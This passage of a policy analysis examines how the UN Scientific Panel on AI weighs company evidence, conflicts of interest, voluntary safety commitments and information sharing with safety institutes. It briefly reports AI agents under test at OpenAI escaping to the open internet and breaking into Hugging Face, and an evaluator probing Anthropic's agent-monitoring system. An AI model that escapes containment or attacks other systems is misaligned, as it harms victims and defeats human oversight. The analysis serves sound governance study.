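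The Forum can also supply expert witnesses, as it did when Meserole testified before Congress. He said he would try to inform the debate without advocating specific policies. His main message was that the newest models' cyber abilities, though impressive, were in line with a long trend. He said that in early 2025 researchers had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models of early 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic then reported 93% for Mythos, which Meserole considered only slightly above the forecast. But someone could have used the same scores to alarm the committee, because the failure rate fell from about 20% for the earlier models to 7% for Mythos, a drop of about two-thirds.

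He also told the committee that efforts to protect American infrastructure would be ineffective without action against adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's without permission, and the copy acquires the abilities but not the safeguards. Distillation may well be a serious danger, but it also lets competitors copy the members' products cheaply, and the sources he cited for its safety and security risks were Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meserole disclosed whom he works for, and much of his other evidence came from universities and a government institute. His testimony is useful, but it would be a mistake to hear only from industry.

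The UN has sometimes made this mistake. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that when the Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, Bengio was the only speaker from outside industry apart from the states' representatives. Company heads can evidently already get a hearing at the UN. The Panel would probably learn more from the engineers who ran the tests, if their employers let them answer freely.

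Finally, the Panel could let the Forum review its drafts. A company's reviewer can spot errors about how a product works but can also press for softer wording. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) deals with this by publishing reviewers' comments with its authors' replies. If the Panel did the same, a company could still object to a finding, but readers could see what it objected to and whether the text changed.

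### The criticism from Umeå

A week after the Panel issued its preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that it had not shown itself to be independent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its* *Independence*, accept that the members are honest. Their complaint is that readers have to take this on trust. (They also ask how independent the Panel is from states, which is a separate problem.)

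The Panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies on developers for many of its claims about what AI can do, from benchmark scores to estimates of how fast agents are improving. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to explain how it corrects for the fact that this evidence comes from developers, though they don't demand that it stop using it.

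This criticism is mostly fair, as the Panel's reliance on Anthropic in its Mythos case study shows. But "developer-adjacent", the critics' term for some of the evidence, is too loose. Their example is the estimate of how quickly the length of tasks that agents can complete is doubling. The best-known source of such measurements is METR, which does not sell models. METR needs access from developers, which is worth declaring, but its position is quite different from that of a company evaluating its own product.

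The Panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry. It does not publish how much each gave, in what form or on what conditions. The members held their first meeting in person in Madrid, so Spain may have contributed the venue or much more. Tucker and colleagues add that none of this is evidence of capture. Their article discloses that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and that the site that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. The disclosure also omits amounts, though this matters less for a short article than for a UN panel.

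The third complaint is that the public cannot see the members' declarations of interest. The UN answers in the FAQ of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that members must disclose their interests. Both statements can be true, because the members may all have given their declarations to officials. When the preliminary report came out, the menu of the Panel's UN-run website had entries for the members, a timeline and other resources, but none for declarations.

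Other scientific bodies vary in how much they reveal about their experts' interests. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and that the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. So a respectable panel can keep the forms private if someone with authority reads them and can act on them. The Panel has no known committee of that kind, which is, if anything, a bigger defect than its lack of a public database.

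### Four members from large technology firms

Four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies, Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that governments disagreed about how independent of states the Panel should be but widely agreed on protecting it from the technology industry. He doubts they have succeeded, partly because critics have accused some of the four members' employers of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

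Four people in 40 cannot impose a conclusion on the rest, but company researchers could make up a much larger share of a group working on one domain. The preliminary report has seven domains, and if the members divided evenly among them, each group would have about six people. Two company researchers in the group on AI capabilities would then make up a third of it. They might also be the only ones in the group who had recently worked on a frontier model, and the others would then tend to defer to them. The Panel does not publish who wrote what, so outsiders cannot tell whether anything like this happened.

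The count also covers only main jobs. A professor may hold shares in an AI company, advise one or run a laboratory on its grants, and Oweke observes that industry pays for much of AI research. Members can have non-commercial interests too. Bengio, for example, is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Tucker and colleagues note that the report gives most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members, and covers the harms of existing systems in much less depth. Catastrophic risk may deserve that prominence, but the Panel has not explained how it chose what to emphasise, so readers cannot rule out that members' interests influenced the choice.

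The Panel can fix some of this on its own. Oweke explains that the resolution creating the Panel left its working methods open, so its leaders have to write the rules themselves. Tucker and colleagues assign the management of interests and funding to member states and the UN Secretariat, and a standing committee with real powers may well need support from both. But any member can presumably publish a declaration of interests now.

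### Excluding company evidence or marking where it comes from

The Panel could avoid the conflict of interest by excluding all evidence from companies. This rule would be easy to understand, and no company could use the Panel to advertise a model.

The rule would greatly limit what the Panel could report. Private firms produce nearly all notable models, and some of the most important facts about those models exist only in company records. Without evidence from companies, the Panel could hardly have written its brief on the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The rule would also exclude evidence that companies would rather not have produced, such as OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked another company. Most people rightly find a source's account more believable when it harms the source's own interests.

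The boundary would also be hard to draw. The Panel would have to decide how to treat a university study that a company paid for, or a government test that depended on the developer granting access. A strict rule would exclude a good part of computer science, while a lenient one would let companies regain influence indirectly.

The alternative is to admit the evidence and label it with who produced it, what access they had and what interest they had in the result. The table applies these labels to evidence the Panel has already used.

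| Evidence | Who produced it | Interest in the result | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about what Mythos can do | Anthropic, the developer | Gains if the model looks powerful and the company looks careful | Little, because Anthropic withheld the model from general release |
| Number of security flaws fixed in Firefox | Mozilla, which used Mythos | Wants a safer browser and credit for it | A good deal, because the browser's code is public |
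| Scores on the CyberGym benchmark | Academics built the test; a developer may have run it | Depends on who ran it | The tasks, and the scores of any model that is publicly available |
| Accounts of the break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI wants to limit the damage; Hugging Face was the victim | Some of it, because METR carried out its own investigation |

The Firefox figures are easier to check than Anthropic's own claims, although the Panel used both for the same case study. Mythos also shows that companies can benefit from emphasizing danger. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is warning the public, but it is also telling customers and investors how good the model is. The Panel therefore has to work out in each case whether a company's interests favor overstating or understating the danger.

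Labels cannot correct for results that a company never published. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests, five turn out badly, and it publishes ten of the good ones. Even though every published result is true and the Panel labels each one correctly, readers see no failures in ten tests when the real failure rate was one in four. The Panel can address this only by finding out how many tests the company ran, which is another reason to ask the Forum for totals.

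Readers may also skip the labels. A minister's adviser with an hour to spare will read the summary and miss a note in the references about where a claim came from. The Panel could address this by letting the source of a claim affect its wording. For example, it might withhold high confidence from any claim that rests only on a developer's word until someone with a different interest has repeated the test.

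Marking provenance is the better answer, mainly because the alternative would leave the Panel ignorant of what governments most want to know. It is also close to what Tucker and colleagues ask for. But it takes more work, and it will succeed only if the Panel is willing to tell a company that its favourite result deserves little weight.

### The ozone precedent

Another UN process has had this problem for more than 30 years. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. To find out how quickly industry could manage without these chemicals, the states set up what became the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, with technical committees on uses such as refrigeration, foams and fire protection. Many of the experts on these committees have worked for companies that made or used the chemicals. They were invited because few other people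 knew whether a substitute would work in a real factory.

The parties to the treaty did not treat these experts as neutral. Under rules the parties revised in 2012, members serve in a personal capacity and declare their interests every year, and the treaty's secretariat publishes the declarations. A member with a conflict can be required to stand aside from part of the work. The committees seek consensus but must report minority views, and the assessment panel may not recommend policy.

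The arrangement worked well for halons, gases used to put out fires. Specialists from the fire protection industry, the armed forces and other users found that much of the gas escaped during tests and training rather than in fires, and that users could cut these emissions quickly. In 1992 governments moved the deadline for ending halon production in developed countries from 2000 to 1994. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, argued in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that this kind of technology assessment was central to the treaty's success, partly because the companies involved learned things they could use.

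It worked much less well for methyl bromide, a pesticide growers use to sterilise soil. Some experts had ties to producers or growers who wanted to keep it, and members disagreed for years about whether the alternatives were good enough. After the phase-out date of 2005, governments could request exemptions for critical uses, and a committee had to judge whether each request was justified. Its methods were also disputed, and in 2004 the parties tightened its procedures, including those on conflicts of interest. Some developed countries continued to use the pesticide under exemptions for more than a decade.

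The difference seems to come from what the experts' employers stood to gain. Halons faced a binding deadline, so a company profited from finding a substitute early, whereas a grower who could obtain an exemption profited if the committee decided that no substitute would do. Experts in both cases were subject to disclosure rules, but those rules could not offset the growers' incentive to have substitutes rejected.

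The position of AI developers looks more like that of the growers. No treaty obliges them to withdraw anything by a certain date, and all six members of the Forum benefit when governments believe that their models are safe enough to sell. Panel members also cannot test claims about a model that its owner keeps private, whereas engineers on the halon committee could test a colleague's claim about a fire extinguisher. Fierce competition among AI companies is one difference that favours the Panel, because it gives each company a reason to find faults in the others' products. According to Fladgate, Elon Musk has proposed that rival developers test one another's models before release. The results would deserve more weight than a company's assessment of its own models, provided the companies had not agreed to be lenient with one another.

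So the ozone experience supports keeping the four industry members on the Panel, but under stricter rules than the Panel is known to have. Their declarations of interest should be public, and they should recuse themselves when their employer's products are at issue. For example, an executive at Google DeepMind could explain to the other members how a developer tests a model, but would leave the room when they discussed Google's models.

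## Voluntary commitments and who judges whether they work

Frontier developers wrote most of the safety rules they follow. In the second edition of the Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. Governments want to know whether these voluntary commitments work, and they may well ask the Panel. The Panel can say much more about whether a type of safeguard works than about whether a particular company has kept its commitments.

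### Compliance, effectiveness and adequacy

Suppose a company promises to run a filter that blocks requests for help with making a biological weapon.

Compliance means the company did what it promised. If it promised a filter, an auditor would check that the filter was running on every model and for every customer the promise covered.

A measure is effective if it reduces the risk. A filter may run exactly as promised and still miss any harmful request disguised as a homework question. To find out whether the filter is effective, testers would have to attack it and compare how far people get with and without it.

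Adequacy concerns whether the promise is enough. If 1,000 people a year make a serious attempt and the filter stops 95% of them, 50 get through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm those 50 could do and what it would take to stop them. People can agree on all of these numbers and still disagree about whether the promise is adequate.

A company can therefore fully keep a useless promise. It can also promise an effective measure that is still inadequate because the company applies it to only one of its models.

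A safeguard may work even if the promise to adopt it made no difference. A company that promised to install a filter might have done so anyway for fear of lawsuits. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies' safety policies call for this kind of response, so the promises may have had some influence, but nobody knows what the companies would have done without them.

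### Which of these the Panel can judge

Adequacy is the hardest question for the Panel to address within its mandate. To call a promise inadequate is to say that somebody should do more, which depends on how much risk is acceptable, and scientists have no special authority to decide that. The Panel can, however, give a conditional answer. If a government sets a limit of ten successes in those 1,000 attempts, the Panel can say that a filter that stops 95% is not enough on its own, because it would let 50 through.

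Whether a company has kept its commitments is a question of fact, so the ban on prescribing policy does not stop the Panel from assessing it. But the Panel would make a poor auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit partly as third-party verification of a developer's safety claims with "deep, secure access to non-public information", which the Panel does not have. Its 40 members, most of whom have other jobs, could not inspect a dozen companies, and a company accused of breaking its word would reasonably expect a hearing that the Panel is not set up to give. The Panel can, however, summarise compliance studies that others publish.

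The remaining question, effectiveness, suits the Panel best. Whether a type of filter stops attackers is a scientific question, and the answer may hold for many companies. A government that accepts the answer still has to decide what to do. Choosing what to measure does involve values, however. A strict filter stops more attackers but turns away more biology students, so a study that counted only attacks would favour the strictest filter. The Panel can address this by reporting both effects.

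### What the companies have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and that four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes three outcomes that signatories are expected to achieve. The text of the commitments lists these as managing risks, being accountable for safety and being open with outsiders. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

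Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, and METR counted 12 that had. It is much harder to check whether a company has stayed within its framework, because the company chooses the thresholds and runs most of the tests.

The Hiroshima reporting framework is a questionnaire for companies on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The G7 countries launched it in February 2025, and the OECD runs it. The OECD publishes the answers in full, so readers can compare what companies claim to do, although the answers are self-reported.

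Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The EU's AI Office can check far more than the public can when a signatory's models pose systemic risks. The signatory must give the office its safety framework and each update to it, arrange for independent evaluators to test its models, and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

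The table shows where nine leading developers stood on 3 June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

| Company | Seoul commitments | Published a safety framework | G7 report | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Yes | Submitted | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | Submitted | Signed |
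| Google DeepMind | Signed | Yes | Submitted | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Yes | None | Declined |
| xAI | Signed | Yes | None | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Mistral | Signed | No | None | Signed |
| Z.ai | Signed | No | None; not based in a G7 country | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No | None; not based in a G7 country | No public position |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No | None; not based in a G7 country | No public position |

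Mistral and Z.ai had not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul two years earlier. This is about as clear a case of non-compliance as public evidence can provide. Whether Mistral has complied with the EU code is less clear, because it could have given the AI Office a framework without publishing it.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump planned to name someone to oversee it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026), but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

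It should be fairly easy to check whether each company has hired an auditor and formed a committee, but harder to learn what the auditors found unless the companies publish the reports. The auditors' independence may also be in doubt if the companies' planned standards body certifies them. The accord is only days old, so it is too early for a useful study of compliance.

Also in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar pledge. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with roughly an employee's access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two earlier attempts. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents,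 and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

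Embedded evaluators could check more than any of the other commitments would allow. An evaluator inside the company can see whether a safeguard is running and can also try to break it, so the same visit can produce evidence of both compliance and effectiveness. How useful that evidence is depends largely on terms that a chief executive's pledge does not settle, such as what evaluators may see and publish. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access and a detailed public report at least every three months, from which the company could redact sensitive passages but not findings it merely disliked. Reports on these terms would give the Panel a regular source of evidence. Without such terms, a company could claim to have kept its pledge after hosting one evaluator for a week.

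### Studies that score the companies

The most direct study of compliance concerns an older set of promises. In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as testing, security and watermarking, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They then searched for information the 16 companies had published about themselves up to the end of 2024.

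The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13% (four indicators). The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which a thief could use to run a copy of the model. The average score in that area was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a promise, not that it had broken one. Several firms that promised to protect model weights mostly do not develop models, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as compliance. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum got the six highest scores, which may mean that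 they behave better or just that they publish more.

Wang and colleagues sensibly conclude that a commitment should state what evidence would show that a company had met it. They suggest, for example, that six months after signing, companies report what they did about each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the adequacy of 12 companies' frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best commitment already made by any of its peers on each criterion. The companies therefore have room to improve even if a young industry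 should not have to meet the standards of nuclear power.

None of the 12 companies scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. This also hampers compliance studies, which can't show that a company exceeded its limit if the company hasn't defined one.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it writes. The standard they chose was one that a member of their own team had helped to develop. Any study of adequacy has to choose a standard, which is a good reason for the Panel to state the standard when it reports the results.

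The Future of Life Institute's index combines all three questions. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 2026. Out of a possible 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta came next with 1.32, and Mistral was last with 0.33. The indicators include results on safety benchmarks, signatures on the commitments described above, and support for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute campaigns for that ban, so a company's overall grade mixes its record with the institute's view of what companies ought to support. The Panel would do better to cite the individual findings.

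According to the index, no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model assessed. In such a trial, some people attempt a task related to a dangerous activity with the model's help and others attempt it without. By running the trial with safeguards on and off, researchers could also measure how much the safeguards reduce the help people get. The index also notes that developers pay some outside testers, which limits the testers' independence.

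Anthropic comes first in both rankings, but the rankings are not fully independent. The institute drew on indicators from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their work, for its grades on safety frameworks.

### Promises that change

A compliance study needs a fixed promise to compare with a company's conduct, but the companies revise their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Of the changes found, 75% weakened or removed a commitment.

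He then checked whether the companies' own accounts of their revisions disclosed each change. For 64% of the material changes, the company did not identify both the commitment and the direction of the change. For 30%, it did not even mention the general class of commitment. By the stricter standard, companies left out 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

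These figures are less certain than they look. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the sample. Only Zhu checked the results by hand. When he repeated the coding, the runs agreed closely with one another, but they used the same model. Zhu's rules also counted a commitment as weaker if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which raises the 75% figure. Still, the general pattern matches what the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed about the largest companies.

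The best-known case is Anthropic's pledge, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

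The change is defensible because, if one developer stops while the others continue, the technology arrives at about the same time and the developer that cared enough to stop has less influence over it. It may also have been more honest for Anthropic to withdraw a promise than to maintain one it did not expect to keep.

On the other hand, a promise to pause matters only when pausing puts the developer at a disadvantage, which happens when it has a close competitor. If every developer will stop only when its rivals do, each can wait for the others indefinitely. One of the institute's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". According to the index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. The new condition is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop a model with intolerable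 risks, because that promise contained no exception for close competition.

Anthropic's revision can make its compliance look better without any change in its conduct, because a decision to continue that would have broken the old policy may be allowed under the new one. Whether a pause by one company would be effective is mostly conjecture, since it depends on how rivals would respond. Whether the weaker promise is enough depends on how one weighs the danger of continuing against the danger of falling behind. The Panel could usefully report what is known about how rivals respond, but it should leave governments to judge whether the weaker promise is enough.

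The Panel should also record which version of a promise it is discussing. In July 2026 it cited Anthropic's policy as evidence that leading developers restrict models above certain thresholds. The reference is dated 2025, but Anthropic had replaced that policy more than four months before the Panel cited it.

Anthropic has at least made such changes easy to follow. Zhu found that it has published a full marked-up comparison with every revision of the policy since version 2.2, whereas xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. A company that shows what it deleted will attract more criticism than one that replaces the file without saying what changed. If the Panel draws on reports of broken or weakened promises, it should note how much each company disclosed, or it will make companies that hide their changes look more reliable.

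### What the Panel has found so far

The Panel found that developers define their own risk thresholds without external verification, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has exceeded its own thresholds. This finding is mainly about compliance, and the thresholds could still be set at the right level.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and describes the evidence of their real-world effectiveness as "thin". Some have no means of measuring results, and others measure only the effort that goes in. The Panel lists effectiveness among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, so in 2026 it could not have told a government with confidence whether voluntary commitments reduce risk.

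The Panel has also come close to judging whether voluntary commitments are adequate. It writes that a "balanced approach" to governance would combine binding law with softer measures such as these commitments, which a reader could easily take as advice not to rely on the commitments alone. That advice may be good, but the limited evidence the Panel describes does not establish it.

The Panel's planned thematic brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness is the obvious place to do better. The brief could take a few common safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or the monitoring of AI agents, and state what each is meant to prevent, who has tested it, how often it failed and whether anyone with a different interest has repeated the test. METR's three weeks at Anthropic would be one entry. Many other entries would be blank, and safety institutes and companies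 could use those gaps to decide which tests to run next.

### When a whole class of safeguard fails

Suppose the brief concludes that filters on dangerous requests fail against a determined attacker. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so if several of them rely on such filters, the Panel may in effect have judged those companies without naming them.

There is a strong case that judging a small class of companies amounts to judging its members, because any informed reader can fill in the names, and a regulator or large customer would certainly do so. In a table of model types in its preliminary report, for example, the Panel rates a developer's ability to prevent misuse of an open-weight model as "almost none", because other people can retrain the model for malicious purposes. Elsewhere in the report, it names Mistral and DeepSeek among the developers of such models. It rates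 the ability of proprietary model developers, which include Anthropic and OpenAI, as "maximum but currently insufficient". A standard UN disclaimer says that information about a company's products implies no endorsement, but this is unlikely to reassure a company whose safeguards the report has called insufficient.

The opposite answer is that a finding about a type of safeguard cannot show how well protected a particular company is. The finding describes how that type performed under certain conditions, and a company may have a better version or use it alongside others. Suppose a company uses three safeguards that each stop 80% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the same trick defeats all three, 20% of attacks succeed. The finding that each safeguard misses one attack in five is the same in both cases. It also gives no grounds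 for accusing a company of breaking a promise, since the company may have installed exactly the safeguard it said it would.

The second answer is right about compliance, and about any company that can show that its defences are materially different. But a company that relies on the failed safeguard alone cannot reasonably claim that the finding does not apply to it. The Panel should publish such a finding, state which versions of the safeguard were tested and under what conditions, and invite companies to submit evidence that their own versions perform better. If it withheld findings whenever readers could guess which companies were involved, it could publish almost nothing about an industry with so few companies.

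However, it should choose its words more carefully than it did in the table. "Insufficient" is a judgement of adequacy, and the Panel did not say what the safeguards were insufficient for. If the Panel reported instead that a fifth of the attacks in a given test succeeded, governments could decide for themselves whether that was too many.

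## How information moves between companies, institutes and the Panel

The Panel can report that a fifth of attacks got past a safeguard only after somebody has run the test and published the result. The company that built a frontier model is nearly always the first to test it. The company may tell a safety institute what it found, and the institute may run its own tests and publish some of the results. The Panel reads what is public, and governments read the Panel's reports. At each step somebody decides what to pass on, and those who receive it cannot easily tell what was left out.

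### From a company's test to a government's decision

A company chooses which tests to run and which results its managers look at, so information can be lost before anyone outside can ask for it. By 26 May 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing had reached the open internet and one of the company's teams had noticed, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. OpenAI conceded in August that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count several missed chances. A government that had asked OpenAI in June for all its safety findings might have heard nothing about these agents, because the company does not seem to have understood the importance of what its own team had seen.

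The company next decides what to tell a government institute, and usually when. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". A company can be selective without being dishonest. If it tested six versions of a model, saw alarming behavior in the fourth and released the sixth, it might send only the results for the sixth, and the institute would never learn about the fourth's behavior.

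If its access agreement allows, the institute then runs tests of its own choosing on whichever version of the model the company provides. In the OpenAI incident, an unreleased model did most of the work, and the company had switched off safeguards that its commercial products have, so an institute that tested only the finished product would have examined a different system.

The institute decides what to publish, but it has to consider the interests of the company and of its own government. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) pointed out in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they expect it to share the results widely. Some results also affect national security, which gives institutes another reason to withhold details.

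The Panel can use information soon after it becomes public. Its report of 1 July cites an account of Firefox's security that Mozilla published in May. But the report covers hundreds of references in about 36 pages, so even a large study may get only one sentence.

Governments often receive a still shorter version through the press. In its press release on the September brief, the Panel wrote of safeguarding "unravelling" but also said it was not predicting a severe loss of control. The news agency dpa-AFX opened its story with the unravelling, changed "safeguarding" to "firewalls", and left out the important qualification that the Panel was not making a prediction.

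How governments then use a finding is hard to trace. On the day of the brief, according to dpa-AFX, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". Diplomats had presumably agreed on the text beforehand, so the brief probably had little influence on it.

### Who can receive what

The table sorts information by how much harm a leak could do.

| Kind of information | Example | Who can receive it |
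|---|---|---|
| Public methods | The Network's guidance on how to run and score a test | Anyone |
| Aggregate results | The number of incidents at all companies combined, or anonymised patterns in how people use a model | Anyone, if the companies agree to release them |
| Results for a named model | How far one model got through a simulated cyberattack | The developer and any institute that ran the test; other institutes case by case; the Panel and everyone else after publication |
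| Security-sensitive detail | Vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed, techniques for drawing out a dangerous ability, or a model's weights | The developer; sometimes an institute or a close ally of its government |

The Panel can currently count on receiving only public methods, although it would learn more from results for named models. Those results are commercial secrets before a model's launch but become less sensitive once the model is on sale, because rivals can often run the same tests.

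The risk of sharing a test result also depends on how detailed it is. Reporting that a model completed six of the ten steps in an attack reveals little that an attacker could use, whereas a log of those six steps could serve as instructions. The Panel needs to know the conditions of the test, such as who ran it and how many attempts they allowed, but it rarely needs the log. Institutes could release the conditions of nearly any test without helping an attacker.

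### The 2025 proposal for the UK and US institutes

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed rules for what the British and American institutes should tell the rest of the Network. At the Network's first meeting, members had promised to share research, test results and tools "as appropriate", which left nearly everything undecided. Thurnherr focused on these two institutes because they had frontier companies in their own countries and therefore had information that other members lacked.

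She argues that both institutes would gain from sharing. If institutes agree on how to test, a company does not have to satisfy ten different sets of expectations, and it has less reason to move to the country with the weakest ones. Openness would also show other countries that Britain and the United States take responsibility for risks that cross borders. Both institutes also have limited staff, and colleagues abroad could take on some of the work if they had the tools and knowledge.

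The main danger is that companies will stop cooperating. If an institute mishandles a company's secrets or passes them on too freely, the company may withhold information in future, and an institute without legal powers can do little about it. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. A rival state could use leaked information to catch up, and a criminal could use an institute's test methods to get dangerous help from a model. Even a result alone can help a rival, because it may point to promising research. Thurnherr adds that safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, since work that makes a system safer often makes it more reliable too.

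Her framework leaves out some lesser concerns. Sharing takes staff time, and an institute that has announced a strategy may find it harder to change it. Institutes that avoid all duplication may also all rely on the same method, with the same flaws.

Before sharing information, an institute would ask whether it might contain a company's proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institute would share it. If either is yes, the institute would keep it from the Network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. Otherwise, at least one answer is unclear, and the institute would decide case by case. Thurnherr sorted the main kinds of information using these rules.

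| Tier | What belongs in it | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers", to share by default | Lessons from setting up an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident | A leak would do little harm, and other institutes could start work sooner |
| "Gray area", to decide case by case | Preliminary research; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed test methods; test results shared after a model's release | Other institutes would learn a lot, but so might attackers, and developers might object |
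| "High trust", not to share by default | Test results before release; access to unreleased models; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; model weights and other trade secrets | A leak could expose a company's weaknesses or help its competitors |

The proposal is easy to apply, but its two questions are only about risk. Once an institute has decided that sharing something would be useful, how useful it would be doesn't affect the decision. Suppose the British institute finds, a week before a launch, that a model often escapes from test environments. Thurnherr's exception would allow the institute to tell trusted allies before the release, when a warning would do the most good, but under the default rule the rest of the Network would not hear of it until afterwards.

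She calls the framework provisional and expects it to need frequent changes. For example, if institutes gained the power to compel companies to share information, they would have less reason to worry about losing the companies' goodwill. She also accepts that her categories are too broad. Incident reports are in the most restricted tier, but she says institutes could share less detailed versions. That exception looks more important after the events of 2026 than it did when she wrote.

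### What would carry over to the Panel

The default-sharing tier would extend easily to the Panel. If a leak would do little harm, the institutes can publish the material, and the Panel can read it without a special arrangement. The Panel would probably gain most from agreed definitions of an incident, because it cannot compare incident figures from countries that count different things.

Agreement and trust matter more as reasons to share information in the gray area, because the Panel reports to all 193 UN member states, most of which are not in the Network. But the Panel has no testers of its own, so it could not take on any of the institutes' work in return.

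The reasons against sharing are stronger. The Network consists of governments that already cooperate closely, whereas the Panel has two Chinese members, a Russian member and four members who work mainly for large American technology companies. A developer might fear that its results would reach a foreign government or a competitor. This fear may be unfair to the members, who serve in a personal capacity, but if the British institute passed unpublished results to the Panel, companies might still give the institute less. The Panel would then eventually have less to read too.

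The Panel would therefore do better to ask for versions that the institutes have already cleared for release. Adan and colleagues suggested that the Network might one day set up an information clearing house. They compared its possible secure channels to those that national financial intelligence units use with help from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. They had exchanges between institutes in mind, but a clearing house could also combine several institutes' results, remove the dangerous details and publish the rest for the Panel and the public.

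### The evidence dilemma

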